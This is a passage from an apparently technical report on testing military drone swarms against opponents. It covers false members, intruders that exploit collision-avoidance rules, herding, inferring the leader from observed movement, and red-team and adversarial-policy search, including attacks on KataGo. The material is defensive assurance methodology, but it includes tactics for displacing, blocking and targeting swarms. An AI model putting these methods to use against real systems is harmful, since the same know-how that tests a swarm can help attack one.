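if the checks are independent. In a swarm with 18 loyal drones, that means about one wrongful expulsion per mission.

Expelling a loyal drone increases the share of false members in the swarm. The fully linked swarm of 20 could withstand six false members that told different lies. If the opponent gets two loyal drones expelled, 12 loyal drones and six false ones remain, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the opponent has not captured a seventh drone.

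How a swarm treats a suspected member matters as much as how it detects one. TII describes Sterritt's proposal for "apoptotic" machines, which have a programmed death as a safety mechanism, like diseased cells. If accusations from within the swarm could trigger this mechanism, an opponent could destroy loyal drones by framing them. Reducing a suspect's influence is easier to undo than destroying it. The suspect could continue to fly and avoid collisions while the other drones checked its reports without relying on them, and a human could decide whether to expel it.

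### A test procedure

Before testing, engineers should write down F, the network condition, how keys are issued and the rule for expelling members. They can then vary the false members in three ways.

The tests should vary the number of false members from zero to at least F + 2. Results with more than F false members are outside the claim, but they show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Invented identities need separate runs.

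Whether false members can prevent a swarm from reaching agreement can depend on their positions in the network. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a small network in which one pair of false members can prevent agreement, while another pair cannot. Tests that choose the false members at random could easily miss the harmful pair. For a given layout of 20 drones, a simulator can try every pair and all 1,140 trios, and field trials can then use the most harmful combinations.

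A member might be false from launch, turn during a handover, or behave loyally until the swarm trusts it. Tests of each case should include obvious lies, lies that fall within the range of loyal members' reports, and attempts to frame a loyal member.

Mission loss is the fall in performance compared with a swarm in which every member is loyal. It is useful to run a third case in which the same members simply go silent. For example, with invented figures for the share of vehicles found:

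| Members | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 loyal | 95% | 92% |
| 17 loyal, 3 silent | 88% | 85% |
| 17 loyal, 3 lying | 60% | 80% |

With the defence off, the swarm loses 35 percentage points when three drones are compromised. Seven of these come from having fewer useful drones and 28 from the false information the compromised drones send. The defence recovers 20 points, but the swarm loses three points from using it even when no drone is compromised. A report that gave only the bottom row would omit that three-point loss.

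Testers should measure time to detection from the first false message rather than the first suspicious result. They also need to count the members that send false messages and are never detected. If the swarm detects 70% of these members in a median of eight seconds and misses the rest, reporting only the median is misleading. As with navigation alarms, testers should record the damage done before detection.

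Finally, testers should count how many loyal members the swarm wrongly expels, both with and without an opponent trying to cause it, and record whether the swarm lets them back in. The detection rate means little without this count, because a detector that expelled every member would also catch every false one. In field trials, the test team can load altered software onto a few of its own drones and keep a separate record of which ones are false. The swarm's operators should not know which drones they are, or how many.

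## Testing movement and exposure near opposing vehicles

An opponent can influence a swarm by flying, driving or sailing close enough for it to react, without capturing a drone or sending a message. The reaction may put the swarm's vehicles where the opponent wants them and may also reveal how the swarm works. Testers therefore need to measure how far an intruder can move a swarm and how much an observer can learn by watching it.

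### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Collision avoidance is harder when both vehicles react. If two drones approach head-on and each swerves by the full distance needed, each may then find its old course clear, return to it and have to swerve again. Reciprocal velocity obstacles, a family of collision-avoidance methods for robots, prevent this by splitting the change of course between the vehicles. In one common version, each drone calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would avoid a collision, makes half of that change and relies on the other drone to make the other half. The drones don't need to communicate, because each can measure the other's movement and assumes that both follow the same rule.

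Suppose two drones are on course to collide in five seconds and need to pass 10 metres apart. Their relative velocity has to change by 2 metres per second sideways. If they share this equally, each drone moves aside at 1 metre per second and covers 5 metres. If only the first drone moves aside and the other holds its course, they pass 5 metres apart. If the other drone steers 3 metres towards the first, they pass 2 metres apart, and if it steers 5 metres towards the first, they collide.

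Real software recalculates many times during an encounter, which helps if the other drone simply holds its course. After supplying 5 metres, the cooperative drone finds that 5 are missing and supplies half of those, then half of what remains. The gap grows to 7.5 metres and then 8.75, if there is time. Recalculating helps less against an opponent that keeps steering in. Suppose the two fly side by side and the opponent moves 2 metres closer between updates. The gap settles at the point where half of the shortfall equals 2 metres:

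(10 − gap) / 2 = 2, so gap = 6 metres

The cooperative drone moves 2 metres sideways at every update. At one update a second, the opponent pushes it 120 metres off its route in a minute. A test that counted only collisions would still record this as a success.

Under the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard. When they cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. An opponent can therefore make an uncrewed boat that follows the rules give way repeatedly by approaching it from starboard. If a vessel that should give way does not, the vessel with priority may manoeuvre once this is clear, and must do so when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A human captain judges when that point has come, but the designer of an uncrewed boat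 has to set a numerical threshold, and an opponent who works out that threshold can stay just short of it.

### Planning for the worst the other vehicle can do

Engineers can instead design a drone to plan for the most dangerous thing the other vehicle could do. One way is reachability analysis, in which they work out where the other vehicle could go, given its top speed and acceleration, and find every situation from which no manoeuvre by the drone would guarantee safety. The drone then has to stay out of those situations.

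Barrier functions achieve something similar with a check at each moment. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to the other vehicle minus 10 metres. The software permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. In other words, the closer the drone gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If α is 0.5 per second, a drone 30 metres from a stationary object may close at up to 10 metres per second, but at 14 metres it may close at only 2.

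If the object is an opposing drone that can charge at 8 metres per second, then in the worst case it uses up 8 metres per second of the permitted closing speed. The swarm's drone may therefore approach at only 2 metres per second when it is 30 metres away, and may not approach at all at 26 metres. Any closer than that, it has to retreat, even if the opposing drone stays in a hover.

A stricter safety rule can make a swarm easier to stop, because the opponent needs fewer drones to block its path. Suppose a swarm has to fly through a corridor 150 metres wide. If every drone keeps 10 metres away from an intruder, the opponent needs about eight hovering drones to block the corridor. If every drone keeps 26 metres away, about three are enough. An assurance case that proves the absence of collisions should therefore also state how much room the swarm needs for the proof to hold.

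The guarantee also depends on the opponent's assumed performance. A drone that can retreat at only 6 metres per second can't indefinitely keep away from one that charges at 8, so its safety claim needs a time limit. The threat model should therefore include the opponent's top speed and acceleration.

Members of the swarm could reasonably use reciprocal avoidance with each other and worst-case avoidance with everyone else. This saves space, but members would then also rely on a captured vehicle or an impostor to do its share of the avoiding. Testers should include an intruder that the swarm accepts as a member but that refuses to give way.

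### Intruders that spread a ring apart

In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) measured how far intruders could displace vehicles guarding a perimeter. Under the guards' protocol, called SHARKS, each vehicle keeps a set distance from a central target and moves away from its nearest neighbour at an angle, so the group spreads out around a ring and keeps circling. The guards do not communicate and cannot check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm.

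The intruders followed nearly the same rules, but they moved away only from each other, at a fifth of the usual pace, and ignored the guards. In the most effective version, they entered the ring together and slowly spread out. The guards made room for them, which left a widening gap.

Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations with 8 to 64 guards and two to eight intruders, and recorded the largest gap in each as a share of the ring:

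| Guards | Intruders | Average largest gap | Gap if guards were evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 2 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 8 | 7.8% | 1.6% |

The last column, calculated by division, shows that two intruders roughly doubled the gap in the small ring and quadrupled it in the large one. The large ring is still harder to get through, but the intruders disturbed it more. The figures give the widest gap during 10,000 rounds of simulation, so they don't show whether it stayed open long enough for anyone to use.

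The intruders never opened a gap in one of the four movement settings, where the guards' step away from a neighbour was twice as large as their step towards the correct distance from the target. Wolf and colleagues seem to have counted these runs as zero in their averages. Excluding them raises the average gap from 13% to about 18%.

The intruders' step sizes always changed along with the guards', so the study didn't test the successful setting against intruders that had chosen their own step sizes. Wolf and colleagues also did not track collisions, and their intruders moved without checking whether the space ahead was free. Real intruders that moved this way would risk crashing, though an opponent with cheap vehicles might accept that risk.

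### Herding a swarm from outside

Other researchers study herding as a way to protect a site from a hostile swarm. If the swarm being assured has to reach such a site, herding is a threat to it.

StringNet is the best-developed example. Defending drones connected by strings form a closed net around the attackers and move them to a safe area. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment* (2019) introduced the method for attackers that move as one flock. Chipade, Marella and Panagou (2021), in *Aerial Swarm Defense by StringNet Herding*, extended it to attackers that split up. Their software groups nearby attackers and assigns a team of defenders to each group.

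The defenders first have to form a line across the attackers' expected path. They succeed if

attackers' travel time − defenders' travel time ≥ time to connect the strings

where both travel times are to the place where the line will form. If the attackers are 600 metres away at 10 metres per second and the defenders need 40 seconds to gather, 20 seconds remain to connect the strings. Attackers that come from a side with few defenders nearby leave less time, so a test from only one direction could be misleading.

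Chipade and colleagues simulated 18 defenders against 18 attackers. The attackers split into three groups, and the defenders enclosed all three and moved them to safe areas. The team also flew three defending drones against one attacking drone in an outdoor netted enclosure. The defenders surrounded the attacker after about 77 seconds and had moved it to the safe area by 149 seconds. However, the software treated lines between the drones as barriers, with no physical strings, and a ground computer directed all four aircraft. The flight test showed that the drones could carry out the manoeuvre, but not that they could hold an attacker determined to get out.

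The method also assumes that the defenders are faster than the attackers and at least as numerous, that a sensor network reports where every attacker is, and that no attacker can cross a string. Most importantly, it assumes that the attackers steer away from defenders. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces* (2020) replaces the strings with triangular nets so that attackers can't escape by climbing, but it also assumes that the attackers avoid obstacles.

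In more recent work, the defenders no longer need to be faster than the attackers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attackers a top speed of 2.5 metres per second and the defenders 2.0. Five numbers describe the defenders' formation: two for its position and one each for its direction, spacing and width of opening. Software trained by trial and reward adjusts these numbers to close an open arc into a loop around the attackers. Wang and colleagues also tried the method with seven robots herding three others.

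Wang and colleagues describe the attackers' strategies as unknown, but this is true only in a limited sense. All the attackers follow one formula that combines avoiding defenders, avoiding each other and heading for the protected site. The training varied the formula's weights and distances, which the defenders did not know. The attackers also could not pass between two defenders less than 3 metres apart. The behaviours considered do not include flying straight at a gap at the risk of losing a rotor.

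A swarm that never gives way is hard to herd, but it will collide with bystanders and friendly aircraft. A possible compromise is to limit how far a drone will move to avoid any one vehicle. Once the drone reaches that limit, it could climb, or leave and return by another route. The limit has to allow for non-hostile traffic in tight spaces, and testers should check how a drone behaves just before and just after it reaches the limit.

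Defences that intercept attackers depend less on the attackers' tendency to avoid defenders. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulated defence that plans as if attackers will take the fastest route. In one run, ten attackers instead weaved, flanked or moved at random, and the defenders intercepted them all. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and attackers that follow fixed patterns are easier to handle than those that change course in response to the defenders.

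### Destroyed defenders that keep herding

A model of herding has to account for losses if the vehicles can shoot at each other. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. In its simulation, armed attackers fly towards a valuable target while steering away from armed defenders. Software searches for the defenders' flight paths that give the target the best chance of survival.

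This search is difficult when vehicles disappear at random, so Walton and colleagues compared simplified models that track each vehicle's probability of survival. Suppose a defender has only a 2% chance of having survived. In the simplest model, the attackers still avoid it with full force. In a weighted model, they avoid it with 2% of that force. In a threshold model, they ignore any defender whose chance of survival has fallen to 50% or less.

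The simplest model contains an error that the search can exploit. It finds paths on which defenders are almost certainly shot down early but go on repelling attackers. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding". It greatly changes the estimate of how many defenders are enough against 50 attackers:

| Model | Attackers' weapons have 10% more range | Defenders' weapons have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
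| Simplest | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | 65 | 30 |

The simplest model gives 21 whichever side has the better weapons, which is a reason to doubt it. An easy test for any model in an assurance case is to change an input that should matter and check whether the answer changes.

To check the models, Walton and colleagues ran each of four sets of flight paths 200 times, with vehicles disappearing at random. The weighted and threshold models predicted well whether the target would survive. The simplest model always predicted survival, even in the two cases where the attackers destroyed the target.

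Even the better models differ by 13 defenders in one column and 7 in the other, and neither is always the more cautious. Walton and colleagues warn against treating these counts as requirements for a real battle, because nobody has calibrated the motion and weapon models against real systems. Random simulations that share the same assumptions can reveal a bad approximation, but they can't show whether real attackers would avoid the defenders. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, look for simple formulas that link a swarm's success to its size, weapon range and rate of fire. They likewise describe their results as properties of their models and leave hardware tests as a separate task.

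### What an observer can learn from movement

Tagging can begin with observation alone, without a transmitter or a paint gun. An observer who works out how a swarm chooses its targets, or which drone the others follow, has identified something to attack.

In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise an attacking swarm's tactics from its movement. In their simulations, unarmed defenders fly towards the attackers to make them manoeuvre. The attackers either communicate to divide the targets among themselves or each pursue the nearest one, and they either aim ahead of a moving target or chase its current position. These two choices give four possible tactics, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

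With ten vehicles on each side, the software identified the tactic with 97% accuracy after 20 time steps, about 15% of an average engagement. Its accuracy was still 80% with 50% noise, when the typical error in a measured velocity was half of the attackers' normal speed. However, the noise results come from models that had observed 58 time steps, so they don't show that the software could reach 80% after only 20 noisy ones.

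Peltier and colleagues identified the attackers' tactics from their velocities, and removing positions from the data did not reduce accuracy. Noise made it much harder to tell whether the attackers were aiming ahead of their targets, but had less effect on detecting whether they were communicating. A swarm that encrypts every message could therefore still reveal that its members are dividing up targets, because they spread out towards different ones.

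The software's accuracy in analyzing swarms stayed about the same or improved as the groups grew from 10 to 100 vehicles a side, because each additional attacker gave it more data. This suggests that making a swarm larger will not make it anonymous.

The test was easy in other ways, though. The simulation was two-dimensional, the observer had a complete track of every attacker and never confused two of them, and all attackers used the same tactic throughout. There were also only four possible answers, and software like this has to choose one of them even when a swarm does something else. Peltier and colleagues looked for real data, but the recordings they obtained from a contest between American service academies covered only about ten engagements, many affected by breakdowns and radio problems. The 97% is best read as a warning that movement can reveal a great deal, rather than as an estimate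 of how accurate an opponent would be using radar in bad weather.

An observer can also provoke a more revealing reaction. Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, proposed a way to plan the defenders' own flight paths for this purpose. For each possible path, a computer simulates how attackers using each tactic would respond. It records the probability that the recognition software gives to the correct tactic and adds up the four probabilities:

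score = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄

The planner then searches for the path with the highest score, within limits on speed, separation and permitted airspace. A path that gives 94%, 60%, 55% and 91% scores 300 out of 400. One that gives 90%, 85%, 80% and 90% scores 345, so it is the better choice even though it is slightly worse at recognising two of the tactics.

To do this, the opponent needs a good model of how the swarm responds, and might get one from a captured drone. The swarm can reveal less by ignoring distant vehicles until they affect its task, but it then has less time to avoid them. Testers should therefore include an intruder that never comes dangerously close and only watches the swarm.

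### Finding the leader and the relay

In some swarms one drone knows the route and the others follow it. An observer can find this leader by timing turns. Suppose the followers turn 0.3 seconds after the leader, and the observer's estimate of the delay has a typical error of 0.6 seconds. After one turn, the error hides the delay. If the errors are independent, averaging over 16 turns reduces the typical error to

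0.6 / √16 = 0.15 seconds

which is half of the delay, so the leader begins to stand out. With 20 drones to compare, the observer may need more turns to be confident. A straight route reveals less, though it is also easier to predict.

A relay drone is easier to find by radio than the other drones because it transmits more often. Suppose each of 20 drones sends one message a second and the relay also repeats the messages of all the others. The relay then transmits 20 times a second, and each of the others transmits once. Encryption hides the contents of the messages but not how often each drone transmits. The swarm could hide the relay by making every drone transmit 20 times a second, but total traffic would rise from 39 messages a second to 400, which would use more battery power and make the whole swarm easier to detect.

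Researchers call hiding the leader from someone who can see every drone's path "private flocking". Designers can train software to pick out the leader in recorded flights, then adjust the flocking rules until the software does badly and the group still stays together. They then retrain the software on the new flights and repeat. The leader might turn more gently, for example, so that its followers' small corrections hide the start of each turn. However, the leader may be hidden only from the software used in this process. Testers should therefore train new software against the finished swarm, and give it radio data as well as flight paths if the opponent could collect both.

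A swarm can also pass the leader's role from drone to drone. If an observer needs a minute to identify the leader and the role changes every 30 seconds, the drone identified will usually no longer be the leader. But the observer may be able to detect the handover, and a captured drone will eventually become the leader.

### Recognisable to friends and anonymous to enemies

Drones need to recognise each other to share work and avoid collisions, and friendly troops need to recognise them to avoid shooting them down. Anything that makes a drone easy to recognise may also help the enemy. For example, The Straits Times described coloured wings on Russia's V2U drones. An enemy who has learned the colour code, perhaps from wreckage, can shoot first at the drone assigned to the most important target.

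Changing the colours between missions would limit the damage, as would assigning them at random, provided every drone received that day's code. With radio, a drone can use a temporary name that changes every few seconds in a sequence only the other members can calculate. They can then follow the drone as its name changes, while the names look unrelated to an outsider. But the outsider may still be able to follow the drone by its position, and capturing one drone could reveal the sequences for all of them.

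Coded challenges used to identify friend or foe involve a similar trade-off, because an enemy may be able to locate the source of every reply. A swarm that replies less often is harder to find but more likely to come under friendly fire. Testers should measure both risks in the same trial, with the same settings. Otherwise, a team could report the friendly-fire rate with the beacons on and the detection rate with them off.

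### What to measure near an opponent

Displacement is the distance between where a vehicle goes and where it would have gone without the intruder. Testers can estimate it by repeating the mission with the same weather and targets but no intruder. They should record its direction as well as its size, because moving 100 metres towards an air defence battery matters more than moving 100 metres away from it. They should also run tests with harmless traffic on paths similar to the intruder's. If a passing crop-sprayer causes as much displacement as a deliberate intruder, the avoidance rule is probably too cautious in general.

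Separation is the smallest distance between vehicles during each encounter. As in the navigation tests, testers should measure it with range instruments and report the lowest values as well as the average, because an average of 12 metres could include several passes at 1 metre. The intruder should hold its course in some runs and steer toward the swarm in others, and it should sometimes approach from the side to which the swarm must give way. Testers should report displacement and separation in the same table, because a designer can improve either one by making the other worse.

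Time to identification runs from the observer's first view of the swarm until the observer names the right vehicle and does not change the answer. The observer should have only the sensors that the threat model allows. Testers should compare the success rate with chance. In a swarm of 20, a guess finds the leader 5% of the time, and an opponent with three missiles has a 15% chance of hitting it by guessing. Testers should also count wrong answers, since a wrong answer may lead the opponent to waste a missile and give the swarm more time.

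Finally, testers should remove the vehicle that the observer chose and measure the mission loss. Suppose a full swarm searches 95% of its area, a swarm without one ordinary drone searches 93%, and a swarm without its relay searches 60%. If an observer finds the relay 40% of the time, the average result is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 93% ≈ 80%

Perfect concealment would reduce the observer to guessing and raise this average to about 91%. A spare relay that kept the search at 85% after the loss would raise the average to about 90%, even if the observer were as successful as before. The spare's benefit is almost as large and depends much less on how clever the observer is. But the opponent may then look for the spare, so the trial should continue until the observer has had a chance to find and remove it too.

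## Finding failures with red teams, simulation and field trials

Each test described so far covers one way to attack a swarm. A real opponent can combine attacks, for example by jamming the relay while an intruder pushes the other drones aside. There are far too many combinations to try one by one, so testers have to search for the ones that cause failures.

A sensible campaign starts with cheap tests and moves on to expensive ones. Software first searches for failures in simulation. Then a red team, a group of people whose job is to make the system fail as an opponent would, uses those results to attack the same swarm. Real drones then fly against simulated threats, and later against real jammers and vehicles on a range. The developers repair whatever failed, and someone mounts a fresh attack on the repaired swarm. Research on other systems suggests that skipping this last attack would be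 a serious mistake, though test directors may be tempted to do so because time and money have usually run out by then.

### Searching in simulation

Analysis can reveal some failures before anyone runs a simulation. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a neural network, that had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. A team then examined how each command could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for returning control to a human might be unsafe.

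Automated search does similar work on a much larger scale. The simplest kind tries conditions at random, while better kinds use each result to choose the next test. The department recommends looking for boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. If a swarm finds 90% of vehicles in a wind of 9 metres per second but only 50% at 10, testers will learn more from a few real flights in that range than from many in calm air.

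Every simulation has errors, and a good search will find missions that fail only because of them, as the search that discovered "ghost herding" did. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 possible missions would fail in reality, and that another 500 fail only because of errors in the simulation. If a search finds all 600, one in six of them would fail in reality, which is still far better than the one in 1,000 that testers would get by choosing missions at random. Testers should therefore fly a sample of the simulated failures and report how many recur, without dismissing the search if most do not.

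Testers need to fly some missions that the swarm completed in simulation, especially those it only just completed, as well as those it failed. Flying only the failures would miss cases where the swarm succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. The department advises comparing the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages.

The opponent is often the weakest part of a simulation. Adversaries develop threats faster than the Pentagon can build detailed models of them, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the 2024 fiscal year report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for independent testing under realistic combat conditions. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

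Simulation speed is another limit. According to the department's guidebook, some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so simulations of it can't be sped up. If a simulated intruder makes one decision a second, 20 million decisions take about 231 days. Running a hundred copies of the simulation at once would cut this to a little over two days, but with 20 drones in the swarm, that might require 2,000 onboard computers or good imitations of them.

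### Opponents trained to beat one system

The most thorough searches train an adversarial policy, an opponent that specialises in beating the system under test. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such policies with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained runners and blockers against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could observe the runner's actions but not its internal workings.

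The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, which received its opponent's joint positions as input, fell over without the blocker touching it.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time but did much worse against the ordinary one, losing 78% of games. Swarm testers can run the same check in simulation. If hiding an intruder from a swarm improves its performance, the weakness probably lies in how the swarm reacts to the intruder.

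Blockers that moved at random and blockers that did not move each won less than 1% of games. A test team that used only these opponents would have concluded that the runner almost never lost. A trained attack may also look like incompetence. An observer who saw a drone wobble near a swarm might assume it was broken and miss its effect on the swarm.

The attack worked less well in a sumo game, where it did worse than an ordinary opponent against two of the three humanoid victims. It did worse still with four-legged robots, whose position takes 15 numbers to describe instead of the humanoids' 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that systems are more vulnerable when an opponent controls more of what they observe. If so, a swarm that has to watch many vehicles at once would be more vulnerable. However, four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, which could explain the result instead.

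### Repairing a Go program and attacking it again

The best evidence on repairs comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but could not read the network's internal values.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules.

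Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. They trained a new adversary with much more computation, though still less than 14% of what was used to train KataGo. The new adversary lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without look-ahead. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. An enemy could likewise do the heavy computation at home to find a swarm's weakness, then teach soldiers to exploit it with ordinary drones.

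KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this repair and tried two others. One used nine rounds of attack and repair, with 18% of each round's training games played against the latest adversary. The other replaced the type of neural network. The new type also lost to ring attacks, so the old type was not the cause. The table shows the repairs for which the researchers measured both the computing and the result:

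| Repair | Losses to the earlier attack | Losses to a fresh attack | Computing for the fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | None by that trick | 95.7% | Under 14% of the program's training |
| Practice on ring positions | 0% | 92% | 8% of the computing for the defence |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the last adversary in the series | A few per cent | 90% | 26% of the program's training |
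| Nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained adversary | A few per cent | 81% | Under 5% of the program's training |

The program looked ahead by different amounts in these games, so the figures do not show which repair was best. But every repair in the table would have passed a test that used only the attack that prompted it, so testing repairs that way is misleading.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players would have handled the differences easily. One entirely different attack made KataGo give away two stones for no good reason, and it won 91% of games with 6% of the program's computing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples from this attack and a new ring attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

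The repairs helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the last adversary's win rate fell to 42% when the program ran a large search of 65,536 positions a move. But a repair can also make a system worse against other opponents. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, which cut its losses to that blocker from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. When they trained it against both kinds of blocker, it still lost to the ordinary one 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners by tripping them up, and won at least as often as the first adversary had.

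After every repair, testers should therefore repeat the old attack and the ordinary missions, and run a fresh search for failures that includes a separately trained attacker. In Go, the separately trained adversary needed much less computing than the one that had developed alongside the program, but it did worse when the program searched further ahead, so neither would have been a good substitute for the other.

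Tseng and colleagues argue that Go ought to favour the defender, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and the program is far stronger than any human. A swarm's opponent has many more options. But the attackers in Go could play as often as they liked against an exact copy of the program, on a board that a computer simulates perfectly, whereas a swarm's opponent may have only one damaged drone and a poor simulator. The Go results are therefore most relevant to swarms when the threat model includes captured software.

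Researchers have begun to use similar methods on groups of vehicles. The 2026 herding software described earlier is an example. The swarm it learned to enclose followed a fixed formula, so it was probably an easier opponent than one trained to resist. A stronger test would retrain the swarm against the herders and then train new herders against the retrained swarm.

### What a failed search is worth

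In three of the nine rounds of the Go experiment, the new adversary did rather badly against the current version of the program. A tester who stopped after one of those rounds could have reported a successful repair. But the final adversary beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that the versions they failed to beat were no more robust than the last version.

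A failed search is evidence only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there was one. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the swarm has a serious flaw, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance that the system has a serious flaw (p) is 50%, and the chance that a red team would find such a flaw (d) is 90%. If the red team finds nothing, the chance that the system has a serious flaw falls to about 9%. If d is only 20%, it falls only to 44%, so the tester has learned very little. In both cases, the tester would report that the red team found no serious flaws.

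Testers can estimate d by planting flaws. They put ten flaws in a copy of the swarm's software and have the red team attack it without telling the team what the flaws are. If the team finds four, d may be around 40% for flaws of that kind, but with only ten flaws it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Real flaws may also be harder to find than ones that somebody thought to plant. The exercise is still useful because it can expose a red team that finds almost nothing.

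A report on a search should include enough detail for a reader to judge d. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | One complete drone, its software and expired keys |
| Effort | 60 working days by people and 4,000 processor-days, in 12 separate training runs |
| Skill | Two electronic warfare specialists and one machine-learning engineer, who found four of ten planted flaws |
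| Limits | Jamming and decoys allowed; no false members |
| Best attack | The swarm missed the convoy in 35% of 200 runs |
| Trend | The attack was still improving when time ran out |

The number of separate training runs matters because the strength of the adversary each run produces depends heavily on luck. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim, each from a different random starting point, and reported the best. The average would describe a typical attempt, but an opponent would use the best adversary it had trained.

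A report can easily leave out how the best attack's success rate changed during the search, but this trend can change how a reader interprets the other results. If the rate stayed at 35% for the last month, that may be close to the limit for that method. If it rose from 10% three weeks before the end to 20% in the final week, another month of searching would probably have produced a better attack.

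### Running a red team and deciding when to stop

Human red teams are useful because they try things that nobody put into the simulation, as the Marines did when they decided on their own to hide under a cardboard box. But people can't try as many variations as software can, and their results depend heavily on who they are. Radio engineers, for example, will tend to find problems with radios.

The red team should not report to a manager whose programme would be delayed by its findings. To save time, it should start with more access than the threat model gives the opponent. If it finds an attack using the source code, it can then check whether an opponent with only a captured drone could have found and used the same attack. The report should identify the attacks for which this is true. An attack found with the extra access still reveals a flaw. Developers may reasonably object to a red team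 that knows everything, but their objection concerns how to interpret the results.

When a search finds a failure, testers should block it and keep searching. Otherwise, a search that is rewarded for any failure will keep returning to the easiest one and may miss all the others. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only because they blocked the passing trick and kept searching. Swarm testers can block a known flaw with a temporary rule in the simulator, long before the developers have a proper repair.

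Managers should set the stopping rule before the search starts, or they will be tempted to stop just after a good week. The threat model gives a minimum. If the opponent has 30 days with a captured drone, the red team needs at least 30 days. It probably needs more, because several enemy teams may be working separately. If one team has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in that time, the chance that at least one of five finds it is

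1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A single red team would miss the same flaw 70% of the time.

A red team can also use its results to judge whether to continue. Suppose it has made 50 successful attacks of 12 different kinds, five of which it has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, gives a 5/50, or 10%, chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. If all 12 kinds had appeared more than once, the estimate would be zero, and the team would be better off changing its methods than repeating them.

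Two separate teams allow a different estimate. If the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 flaws between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones, so more than four probably remain.

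Finally, the red team should hold back some of its attacks from the developers. Once developers have trained the swarm on an attack, it no longer fairly tests how the swarm handles new ones.

### Real drones against simulated threats

The next stage flies real drones but simulates part of the opponent. The American Air Force and Navy have used a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping in this way. According to DOT&E, it combines live aircraft and ground threats with a model of how their weapons perform, and removes aircraft from the fight as soon as the model registers a kill. A swarm test could similarly send home any drone hit by a simulated missile, so that the others had to continue without it in real wind, with real radios and batteries.

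Injecting faults is a good way to test how a swarm copes with losses, but a poor way to test whether it can resist deception. If testers feed a false position directly into a drone's software, they bypass the antenna and receiver that might have rejected the false signal. They also can't tell whether the enemy's transmitter would have been strong enough to cause the error, so the drone may do better or worse against a real one.

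Testers can also use surrogates in place of the final drones. The Department of Defense recommends trying autonomy software on surrogates before installing it in the final vehicle, starting with simulated physics and small drones and ending with converted fighter jets. Crashing a surrogate costs less than crashing the final vehicle. But a surrogate that turns more slowly than the real drone will leave different gaps in a formation, so testers need to repeat the important attacks on the final vehicle.

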